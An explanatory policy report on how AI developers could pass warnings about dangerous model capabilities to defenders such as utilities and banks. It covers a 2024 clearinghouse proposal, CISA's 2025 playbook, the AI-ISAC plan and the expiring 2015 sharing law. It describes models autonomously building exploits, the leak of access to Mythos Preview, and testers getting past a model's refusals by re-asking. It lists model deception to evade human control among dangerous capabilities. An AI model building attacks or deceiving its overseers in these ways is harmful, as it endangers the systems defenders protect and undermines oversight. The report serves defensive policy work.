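# Channels for passing advance capability warnings from AI developers to defenders

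## What a capability warning is and who must act on it

A capability warning is notice that an AI model can do, or soon will do, something that changes what attackers can achieve. It might concern a model that can find unknown flaws in an operating system, copy a bank customer's voice well enough to pass a security check, or guide a novice toward a biological weapon. Defenders are the people and organizations able to reduce the resulting harm, including maintainers of widely used software, banks, hospitals, water utilities and health agencies. Hardly any of them build AI models, so their advance knowledge comes from the handful of companies that build frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time), or from someone those companies have told.

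Industries and governments have exchanged security warnings through standing channels since the late 1990s. Those channels developed to handle attacks and software flaws. They are less suited to warnings about what an AI model can do, because defenders may not yet have an attacker to look for or a patch to install.

### Why the developer knows first

A developer trains and tests a model, and usually has its own staff use it, before deciding whether to release it. Apollo Research (2025), a company that tests AI systems for safety, uses the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only inside the organization that developed it. This stage lasts weeks or months at the leading companies, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Acharya and Delaney note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI released GPT-5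 in August 2025, it already had another model with gold-medal results in a top mathematics competition, which it would not release for months. They expect abilities in hacking and bioweapon design to appear first in such unreleased models.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows the order of events. According to its system card (the developer's published test results), early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. Anthropic took 24 hours to check that the model would not damage internal systems, then opened it to staff on February 24, 2026. Testers found that it could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested it. On April 7, six weeks after the first internal use, Anthropic announced the model and gave access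 to a small number of organizations that maintain important software.

A developer still sees only part of what its model can do. Anthropic admitted in the same document that it had found oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model. Some abilities surface only after release, when outsiders try things that the company's testers did not. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* therefore lists government evaluators and independent researchers, along with company staff, among those who might discover a capability.

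Laws in California and New York and a code of practice in the European Union now call for developers to report on the risks of internal use, as Maheshwari and colleagues describe. Those reports describe the developer's own safeguards and the remaining risks, and are not meant to tell a browser maker or a water utility what to prepare for.

### How it differs from reports of threats, flaws and incidents

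Security staff already receive three kinds of report that people easily confuse with a capability warning. All three came out of a July 2025 episode involving SharePoint, Microsoft software that many organizations run on their own servers to share documents.

A vulnerability report describes one flaw in one product, which the recipient must then find and patch. In the 2025 SharePoint attacks, the flaw was cataloged as CVE-2025-53770, a variant of one that Microsoft had patched earlier the same month, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). A threat report describes what attackers are doing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that intruders were planting a backdoor called ToolShell, which let them into a server without a password, so administrators knew what to search for. An incident report describes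 what has already gone wrong. Early press accounts said at least two US federal agencies had been breached, and the count later passed 400 agencies and companies, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

A capability warning about the same kind of software would instead have been that a new model can find and exploit flaws in server software with little expert help. Such a warning is useful because it comes before anyone has been harmed. The Federation of American Scientists wanted a separate system for these warnings because incident reporting starts too late to prevent the worst cases. But a capability warning names no product or attacker, so each recipient has to work out what it means for its own systems.

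Recipients of a warning can do much more than patch software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) groups responses by where they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes dangerous use less likely even though the capability has spread. Defense blocks or reduces the initial harm from such use, and remedy limits the damage that follows. For an attack on a water plant, avoidance might mean stronger policing of criminal hackers, defense might mean pumps that accept no commands from the internet, and remedy might mean a stock of bottled water.

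### Who is involved

Developers train the models and hold the earliest evidence of what they can do. Testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), are public bodies that examine models, sometimes before release. Cyber agencies, such as CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advise their countries on attacks and security flaws. Sector regulators each oversee one industry and can often require its firms to act. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are membership bodies through which firms in one sector exchange threat information. Operators run the systems that attackers would target and, together with the makers of their software, do most of the protective work.

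Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) began with a US presidential directive of May 1998, which authorized each critical infrastructure sector to set up its own. They are in the private sector, usually under nonprofit companies, and their members govern them, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight*. An ISAC gathers reports from members and other sources, analyzes them and sends members what they can use. The National Council of ISACs, formed in 2003, links 28 organizations. Their operations centers hold daily and weekly calls, exchange daily reports and run joint exercises.

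The U.S. government also divides its role by sector. A federal agency with knowledge of the industry leads in each one, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water and the Treasury for finance. Government and industry often work together. For example, national water associations and research foundations set up WaterISAC in 2002 in coordination with the EPA, according to the State of Wyoming.

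An ISAC can get a message to its members within a day but cannot make them act on it, and a firm that has not joined may never see it. A regulator with supervisory powers can reach every firm it oversees and demand an answer, though guidance and inspections take longer. Neither was designed to judge AI models, so both need someone earlier in the chain to explain what a test result means for a bank or a pumping station.

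### Five steps from discovery to protection

For a warning to do any good, someone must find the capability and someone must judge it serious. The developer or another finder must then tell somebody outside, who must pass the warning to the people who run systems, and those people must act on it. An invented case shows how each step can fail. Suppose a new model can write working attacks on a make of pump controller common in small waterworks.

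1. Finding. The developer's testers try the model on browsers and web servers. Nobody thinks of pump controllers, and the company releases the model without noticing the ability.
2. Judging. A tester does try a controller, and the attack works once in twenty attempts. The team files the result as a curiosity, although an attacker with a patient machine can make twenty attempts before lunch.
3. Telling. The team is alarmed, but the company's lawyers hold back the letter because they fear liability and the loss of trade secrets. (The Federation of American Scientists gave both fears as reasons why a company might stay silent.)
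4. Passing on. The developer informs a national cyber agency. The agency briefs the large utilities it knows, and none of them uses this controller.
5. Acting. The right waterworks receives the bulletin and understands it, but has no money for new controllers until the next budget.

A warning leads to protection only if all five steps succeed. If each succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of warnings would end in protection (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The manager of the waterworks would also find it hard to tell which step had failed, because no message arrives whether the failure was in finding, judging, telling or passing on.

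### When a warning is in time

Even a warning that gets through all five steps can come too late. Lead time is the time between when a defender learns of a capability and when attackers have it. Adaptation time is how long the defender needs to turn the warning into working protection. A warning is in time if lead time exceeds adaptation time.

Both quantities are specific to each defender, and adaptation time also depends on the remedy. Suppose the waterworks hears about the pump attack nine months before criminals have a model that can carry it out. Replacing the controllers takes fourteen months, so the warning comes five months too late for that remedy. Disconnecting them from the internet takes only two weeks, so the warning leaves plenty of time to do that.

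The lead time depends mostly on how fast a capability spreads. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that once one developer reaches a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it falls quickly. Controls on who may have that ability must then cover more and more people, and become less effective. Toner thinks controls can still provide extra time, which society should use to work on defenses.

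A common yardstick for the buffer is the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run. For hacking, measurements in 2026 put it at 4 to 7 months (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) and at 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Write *g* for this lag and *d* for the delay before a given defender hears of the capability. If attackers get it from an open-weight model and no sooner, then

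lead time = *g* − *d*

and the warning is in time when *g* − *d* is greater than the adaptation time. With a lag of six months, a defender who hears after two has four left. A forecast can arrive before the capability exists, which makes *d* negative and the lead time longer than the lag. Toner accordingly recommends better forecasting along with modest delays to open release. Toner also concedes that the buffer may prove too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that event the lead time is zero.

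Adaptation time is easy to underestimate because a fix protects users only once they install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime. Anthropic had Mythos Preview work backward from 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built 8 working exploits on its own. It also worked from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to source code, and built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. By October 2026, this no longer required a closed model. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Better tools help defenders too, but *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders preferential access to AI, observes that defenders often adopt such tools later than attackers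 do.

### Two kinds of release, two clocks

Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, where the company can watch for misuse, tighten filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Attackers get the capability when they evade those controls, steal the model, or obtain an equivalent from another developer. Nobody knows beforehand how long after release this will happen, but the developer has some power to delay it.

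An open-weight release ends defenders' lead time, because attackers can have the model the same day. Until a defender's protection works, attackers can use the capability against it. The developer cannot undo the release. As AISI points out, users can strip out safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. The safeguards that ship with such models may be weak anyway. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

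An open release can leave defenders little time to act. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got controlled access in the meantime. A defender can disconnect a pump controller in two weeks, but replacing one takes far longer. Closed models had reached a similar level months earlier, so defenders who had followed them had more time. For most defenders, news of such a closed predecessor is the useful warning about an open-weight model.

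### Telling more people

Sharing a warning with more recipients lets more organizations prepare, but it also increases the risk that the information will leak or that someone will misuse it.

Microsoft has faced this choice for years with advance notice of software flaws. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies early details so they can prepare protections for their customers. The members included at least a dozen Chinese firms, which learned of patches at least 24 hours before the public. A 2021 Chinese law requires anyone who finds a vulnerability to report it to the government within 48 hours. After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the flaws. It has not published a finding, so the leak remains a suspicion. Microsoft had previously accused one Chinese member of a breach in 2012 and suspected at least two more in 2021. In July 2025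 it stopped sending code that demonstrates a flaw to members in countries with such reporting laws. Claims Journal reported that these members now get a general written description when the patch comes out.

Access to a model is even harder to contain. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used it for attacks. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of employees probably had access, even though Anthropic had given it to only about 40 companies.

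The danger of a leak depends largely on what leaks. Someone who learns only that a model can attack pump controllers still needs access to such a model. Code that exploits a particular flaw works immediately on every unpatched machine, and access to the model gives an attacker the capability itself. Developers can therefore share a bare warning with many more people than flaw details or model access, although the warning may still show attackers where to look.

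Secrecy also prevents defenders outside the circle from learning from what those inside have found. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update. In May 2026 it published some of the reports on its work with Mythos Preview early because it thought other software makers needed to act urgently, as Mozilla explained in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

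## The 2024 proposal for a national clearinghouse for dangerous AI capabilities

In June 2024, O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and three colleagues proposed the fullest design for a channel that carries capability warnings to defenders, in Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. The plan, which nobody has built as designed, centers on a US government clearinghouse that would receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities, check and rank them, and pass them to agencies that could respond. The team revised the plan repeatedly while interviewing 66 people from governments, AI companies, testing groups, think tanks and universities.

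### What the scheme would cover

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of a dual-use capability from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order defines it as a high level of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception (Federal Register, 2023). O'Brien and colleagues suggested adding persuasion and manipulation, and the ability to operate or replicate without human help. They call these abilities "dual-use" because many can also serve defense. For example, a model that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for the software's maintainer too.

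The definition does not specify how serious a "serious risk" must be. Many of the experts interviewed raised this problem unprompted. With a vague definition, a cautious company might report everything to avoid liability, while another might report nothing because it could not tell whether the law would protect it.

### Following one report

The proposal gives a hypothetical example. A developer's own testers find, partway through a model's training, that the model can discover and exploit flaws in the systems that run critical infrastructure. The developer is the finder in this example, but an outside tester could also be one.

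The company sends a report to the clearinghouse, which the proposal calls the coordinator. The report identifies the model, lists every test for dangerous capabilities with its results, and describes the company's safeguards and the computing power used in training. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because a thief could use them to build a competing system.

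Staff at the coordinator confirm that this is a hacking matter and send it to CISA, which leads the working group on cyber threats. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council, which coordinates the government's response to emergencies. Meanwhile, the developer strengthens its protection against theft and restricts use of the model. Federal agencies then work with the developer to find flaws in several infrastructure sectors and have them patched. A year later, a hostile country has a comparable model, but its attacks achieve very little.

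That good outcome depends on defenders having a year. In 2026, open-weight models were measured to be four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so defenders would now have to do the same work in just over half the time or less. Discovering the capability during training would give them some extra weeks, but only if the developer reported it immediately.

In a second invented case, academic researchers testing a biological design tool before its release get it to produce plausible designs for dangerous viruses. Some of the designs would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order, because that screening looks for similarity to known pathogens. The working group confirms the finding in a Defense Department laboratory. Over the longer term, agencies and DNA companies develop screening that does not depend on similarity alone, and health agencies explore using the tool to design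 vaccines. In the scenario, many others could build such a tool within 6 to 12 months, but the proposal does not estimate how long the new screening would take, so it is unclear whether the warning would come early enough.

### Which reports are mandatory, and who sees them

Developers of the largest models would have to report. A companion memo for the Federation of American Scientists set the threshold at models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and proposed letting officials change it as methods improved. Everyone else could report voluntarily, including company employees, outside testers and smaller developers. Employees would need legal protection because many had signed nondisclosure agreements. In the biology example, the academics would tell the developer, which would then have to inform the coordinator. If it didn't, the academics could inform the coordinator themselves.

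The proposal did not set a deadline for these reports, though it cited a 2022 law that gives infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a cyber incident. It also left the scale of urgency for others to write, modeled on a CISA system that sorts software flaws by the response they need, from "Track" to "Attend" to "Act". An equivalent for AI would consider factors such as the possible harm to the public and how easily someone could exploit the capability. The categories would still need agreed definitions, since one official might use "high" for a danger of 10 expected deaths and another for 1,000. For threats of hundreds of deaths or more, the president and the National Security Council would take over.

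The coordinator would see the full report. It could withhold details that a working group did not need, such as the names of testers. Each group would bring together agencies, companies and civil society organizations under one lead agency, and the authors tentatively proposed these leads:

| Threat | Proposed lead |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
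| Hacking | CISA |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Deception, persuasion and political manipulation | CISA |
| Model autonomy | A team within the coordinator |

The plan is much more detailed on how a report reaches these agencies than on how news of it reaches a hospital or a waterworks. The hacking group's draft membership included energy and Treasury officials but nobody from the Environmental Protection Agency, the lead agency for water. The Treasury was missing from the deception group, although a model that can imitate customers' voices would matter a great deal to banks. Sector agencies were expected to join the response later, but each added step would shorten the lead time.

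### The analogy with software flaws

The scheme borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, sometimes through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The maker prepares a patch before the details become public. O'Brien and colleagues kept the private report, the coordinator and the head start for defenders.

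The proposal described the resemblance to software vulnerability disclosure as loose. The main difference is that no single vendor can patch an AI capability. A browser maker can repair a flaw in its own browser for everybody who installs the update. A developer whose model can attack browsers can restrict that model, but it cannot stop another company from training an equally capable one, and browsers remain as vulnerable as before. Protection has to come from many organizations, each changing its own systems. For this reason, the proposal called for one central office to receive reports but left the response to separate agencies with knowledge of each threat.

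A capability also has no natural end point like the patch for a software vulnerability. Secrecy gives defenders time only while hostile actors don't know about the capability or can't access a model that has it.

### Why the memo chose an export control agency

The longer proposal identified no obvious agency to house the coordinator. It considered CISA, the US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Department of Energy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. The companion memo asked Congress to fund BIS as the clearinghouse, make reporting to it compulsory, and name a lead agency for each threat. The Federation of American Scientists memo put the cost at $8 million a year for 15 staff handling 100 to 1,000 reports.

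BIS was attractive mainly because it already received such reports. Executive Order 14110 had directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models with dangerous capabilities of the kind described above. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior. Until the department set other criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to gather information about industries that support national defense.

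BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, and proposed a permanent rule that September. According to the Federal Register (2024), companies would notify BIS every quarter of large training runs under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, including about test results, and the companies would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The reporting threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule mostly targeted future ones.

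This schedule suited a survey of industry better than a warning system. Suppose a developer had filed its notice on April 15 and discovered a new hacking ability the next day. Its next notice would be due on July 15, and even if BIS sent its questions that day, the answers could arrive as late as August 14. After this four-month delay, defenders would have at most three months of the open-weight lag left, and possibly none. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute asked BIS to require developers to disclose unforeseen system behavior within a week of discovering it. In *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, IAPS asked for a voluntary reporting route for individual employees and third parties, which the 2024 proposal had also recommended.

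### What the revocation removed

On January 20, 2025, less than a year after BIS sent its survey, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This halted the proposed rule and the requirement for companies to submit safety test results, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Companies could still report their findings to the government voluntarily.

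The revocation also removed the best argument for putting the clearinghouse in BIS, since the bureau was no longer receiving the reports. The authors' memo had warned that a new administration might overturn the reporting duty or that a court might strike it down, and the longer proposal noted that officials had previously used the power behind it only for limited surveys of the defense industry. They therefore wanted Congress to put the duty in law. Failing that, they suggested written agreements in which a developer would promise accurate and complete information and the government would promise to limit how it used and shared that information.

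### Objections and replies

The clearinghouse could become a target because its files would describe the most dangerous abilities of several companies' models. A leak could harm both the companies and the public. The proposal sought to limit this risk by collecting little information, exempting trade secrets from public records requests and applying strict security standards. These measures protect the companies' methods better than the warning itself, because the test results have to be in the file for anyone to act on them. Concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems creates the same risk for the clearinghouse ordered in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

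False alarms could also overwhelm a small office. O'Brien and colleagues cited the CyberTipline, a US hotline for reporting child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing its reports. They proposed standard forms, agreed thresholds and electronic signatures that would give priority to reports from trusted finders. The working group would then verify serious claims. Without government testers who can repeat a developer's experiments, an agency would have to take the developer's word, so O'Brien and colleagues also asked Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute.

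Some of the experts interviewed worried that a system that reacts to sudden jumps could miss a danger that builds up through many small improvements, none of them alarming enough to report. The memo accepted this limitation at first, proposing a small "fire alarm" that Congress could later expand into continuous monitoring. It reported no immediate concern, as of mid-2024, that existing models could meaningfully help attackers threaten national security.

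The proposal responded to the complaint that reporting would burden developers by saying that the duty would apply only to a few large companies with the means to comply. BIS's estimate for its rule supports this response. It put the total at 5,000 hours a year across all companies, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work. A stronger criticism is that the trigger, training compute, is only a proxy for what a model can do, as the proposal acknowledged. A smaller model with better methods could be dangerous without crossing the threshold. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) also objected to the computing thresholds.

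BIS has no duty to defend hospitals, power grids or other potential targets. The authors replied that a coordinator only has to send each report to the right place, while the lead agencies do the defending. But they conceded that in 2024 BIS lacked both the mandate and the resources even for that role, and that it shared little of what it received with other agencies.

### What has been built since

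An order of June 2026 provides for a federal clearinghouse led by the Treasury, but it covers only cybersecurity, and developers can choose whether to take part in the order's scheme for testing new models. An information sharing and analysis center for AI is also planned. O'Brien and colleagues had doubts about that idea when senators raised it in 2024, because a center covering every kind of AI risk might receive too many reports to handle the urgent ones quickly. State and European laws have brought back compulsory reporting to regulators.

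Anthropic put part of the hacking scenario into practice in April 2026, when it gave software maintainers access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws. But government and industry still have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI, according to War on the Rocks, a national security publication.

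## CISA's 2025 playbook and the planned AI information-sharing center

In January 2025, seven months after O'Brien and colleagues proposed their clearinghouse, the US agency CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a voluntary guide for companies that want to report security problems involving AI. Companies send their reports to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry, other federal agencies and foreign governments. CISA wrote the playbook mainly for attacks on AI systems, so a developer with a capability warning would have to fit the warning into a form meant for reporting attacks.

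The playbook grew out of two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organizers wanted to learn how companies would handle a cyber incident involving an AI system and what they would share with the government. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI tested a draft of the playbook. The day it was published, Axios' *Codebook* (2025) described the playbook as a plan for trading details about ongoing threats to AI models.

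### What a company reports

The checklist has nine headings. If attackers got a hospital's AI assistant to reveal patient records, for example, the hospital would tell CISA whether it had confirmed the attack, how it noticed, and which internet addresses and times were involved. It would name the model and version, estimate how many patients were affected, and describe any fix. It would also include the prompt the attackers used, the assistant's response, and anything it knew about the attackers. CISA accepts incomplete reports, and organizations outside the JCDC can send them by email.

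The reporter can limit further sharing with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a color code that security staff use worldwide. Direct recipients can't pass on information marked red, so a small waterworks would probably never see a red warning, even a relevant one. They can share amber information within their own organization and with clients who need it, and green information with a wider professional community. Anyone can publish information marked clear.

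CISA says it combines each report with other information, checks and analyzes it, removes identifying details and adds context. It may then share the result with companies, other agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners, within the limits of the label. It can also notify victims, help disrupt the attackers' infrastructure, publish threat intelligence or offer its services to organizations at risk. The guidance does not commit CISA or the companies to any deadline.

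### Where a capability warning would fit

A developer that found its new model could attack pump controllers would have no suitable answer to the checklist's first question, which asks whether the information concerns an incident, an attempted attack, scanning or suspicious activity, because none of these would have happened. It would also have nothing to enter under the headings for victims, attackers and methods of detection. It could name its model, but the heading for this is meant for AI systems that an attack has affected.

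The checklist covers serious vulnerabilities that nobody has yet exploited, so if the model had found a particular flaw in a particular controller, the developer could report that flaw. (CISA sends unpublished attack code through a separate, more secure route.) But the checklist has no place to report the model's broader capabilities.

CISA also invites partners to share "trends, pre-release publications, and assessments" before anything has gone wrong, and to propose technical discussions of emerging threats. This invitation is separate from the checklist and is the best opening for advance capability warnings. A developer could reasonably use it to send its test results or an early copy of a system card. But the checklist leaves out details a recipient would need to work out its lead time, such as how often the attack succeeded, how much skill the user needed, or when a comparable open-weight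 model might appear.

The playbook doesn't cover biological dangers. CISA excludes "AI safety topics", which it defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and tells companies to handle them through their own procedures. Read literally, the exclusion would also cover an attack that poisons a town's water or empties its bank accounts. CISA presumably didn't intend this, since its job includes protecting such systems, but a cautious company lawyer could still hesitate over the wording.

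### Little sign of use

Public examples of companies using the checklist are hard to find, but that proves little because CISA removes names and many reports would carry labels that forbid publication. The government's response to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 is better evidence, since a working channel should have been useful then. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director led the early calls with companies, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, took part. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes two sources who told Axios that CISA had taken a back seat in the response.

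Staff cuts had also weakened CISA's ability to receive warnings. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom at CISA to contact with threat intelligence, although many of the remaining employees were experienced. Having a known contact matters more for capability warnings than for routine reports, because a company can send a list of hostile internet addresses to a mailbox, but someone has to discuss an ambiguous test result with the people who produced it.

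CISA's role was still unclear by the autumn. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was missing from public discussion of the new task force, and that experts thought its absence could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators. On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cited Reuters. These reports would go from operators to the government, the opposite direction to a capability warning.

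### The AI-ISAC plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. The plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the former US AI Safety Institute). The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC organized around a technology instead of a sector, as Cybersecurity Dive noted.

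Six months later, officials were still deciding what the center should look like. On February 3, 2026, Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and told reporters that a draft memo with several options was circulating among agencies. He could not give a launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had or creating a center so unsatisfactory that the industry would later set up its own. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a launch.

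IT-ISAC, the existing center for the technology industry, thinks the government should drop its plan for an AI center. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its paper on the subject, argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has proposed a separate center for phishing or custom malware. Members need a ranking of all the threats they face, which a center for a single technology cannot give them. Sector centers also know how a threat affects their own industry. IT-ISAC already runs forums on AI threats, and the centers exchange information through their national council. The government can send these centers any intelligence it has about AI-driven attacks today.

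IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members, but its argument is persuasive where the information concerns attackers. For a bank learning about cloned voices, another bank's experience is more useful than a general briefing on AI. However, relying on existing centers works only if they have the money to do the work, and the federal government has cut its support for the one serving state and local governments.

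The main argument for a new center is that AI affects every sector, a fact IT-ISAC uses to argue against one. Without a new center, a developer whose model can attack many kinds of equipment would have to decide which sector centers to tell, and might leave out the one for water, for example. With an AI-ISAC, developers could compare findings and brief the government together, and federal agencies could then alert operators in all sectors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's involvement could also bring in people who know how to evaluate models, expertise the sector centers mostly lack.

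That advantage depends on what information the center would share. Nextgov listed threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports, and the wording of the Action Plan suggests the same scope. An AI-ISAC limited to these would leave out capability warnings, as the playbook does. Developers could fill that gap without a new institution by sending the warnings to the National Council of ISACs, provided that someone competent had checked them first.

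### What the 2015 law protects

None of these channels works if lawyers advise companies to say nothing. A company may worry that a regulator will use its report against it, that a journalist will obtain the report through a public records request, or that a court will treat a discussion between competitors as collusion. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce such fears, after companies and others described the need for protection.

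The law lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the government and with one another, "notwithstanding any other law". The statute defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, malicious scanning or a method of defeating a security control. A defensive measure is something that detects or blocks a threat. Companies that follow the law's rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing itself, including antitrust suits. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, regulators may not use them for enforcement, and companies keep their legal privilege and their rights in proprietary information.

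CISA states in the playbook that AI-related information qualifies for legal protection only if it is an indicator or a defensive measure. A report of a specific flaw that a model discovered clearly seems to qualify. A bare statement that the model is good at attacking pump controllers is more doubtful, because it identifies no flaw or method. The law therefore protects the sharing of flaw details more firmly than the sharing of general warnings, even though leaked flaw details would do more harm. The law does not cover warnings about biological weapons.

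Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence, is more optimistic. In *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them, for example to mention distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Defenders would benefit from hearing about these attacks because successful copying could make a capability spread sooner.

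Even a broader definition would leave developers with a large worry about liability for the model, because the law protects only the act of sharing. Suppose a developer warns CISA in March that its model can break into hospital systems, releases it in April, and is sued in June by a hospital that attackers broke into using the model. The hospital could sue over the release, though not over the warning, and would want to show what the company knew in March.

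### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the 2015 law to expire after ten years and has extended it only for short periods since that term ended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) gives the dates of the first two lapses, and Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) covers the latest extension.

| Dates | Status of the 2015 law |
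|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force on a short renewal |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force on a second renewal |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding bill |

The February renewal was retroactive to September 30, 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that shared information during the gaps were therefore eventually protected, but they could not have counted on this when deciding whether to share. The first lapse also raised doubts about taking part in ISACs, and the November renewal resolved them, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025).

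Established members seem to have kept sharing much as before. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding it. That discouragement is a worse problem for capability warnings than for ordinary threat data, because banks have exchanged reports of attacks for decades and have the habits and contacts to continue, while AI developers are new to sharing and need their lawyers to approve it under a law that may expire within the month.

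The obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee. He will support one only if Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies over what users post. His objection stems from the past conduct of the agency CISA, which shares its initials with the law. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two. Trump administration officials want a simple extension.

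On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. They argued that AI now finds and exploits flaws so fast that defenders need legal certainty to share information in time. Only the House version of the bill includes the ten-year renewal. Unless Congress acts, the protections will lapse again on December 11. The longer-term prospects are better, because Democrats won the Senate in November and will take the chair from Paul in January. Before the election, Roll Call suggested that a Democratic majority could negotiate a version suited to AI.

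### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

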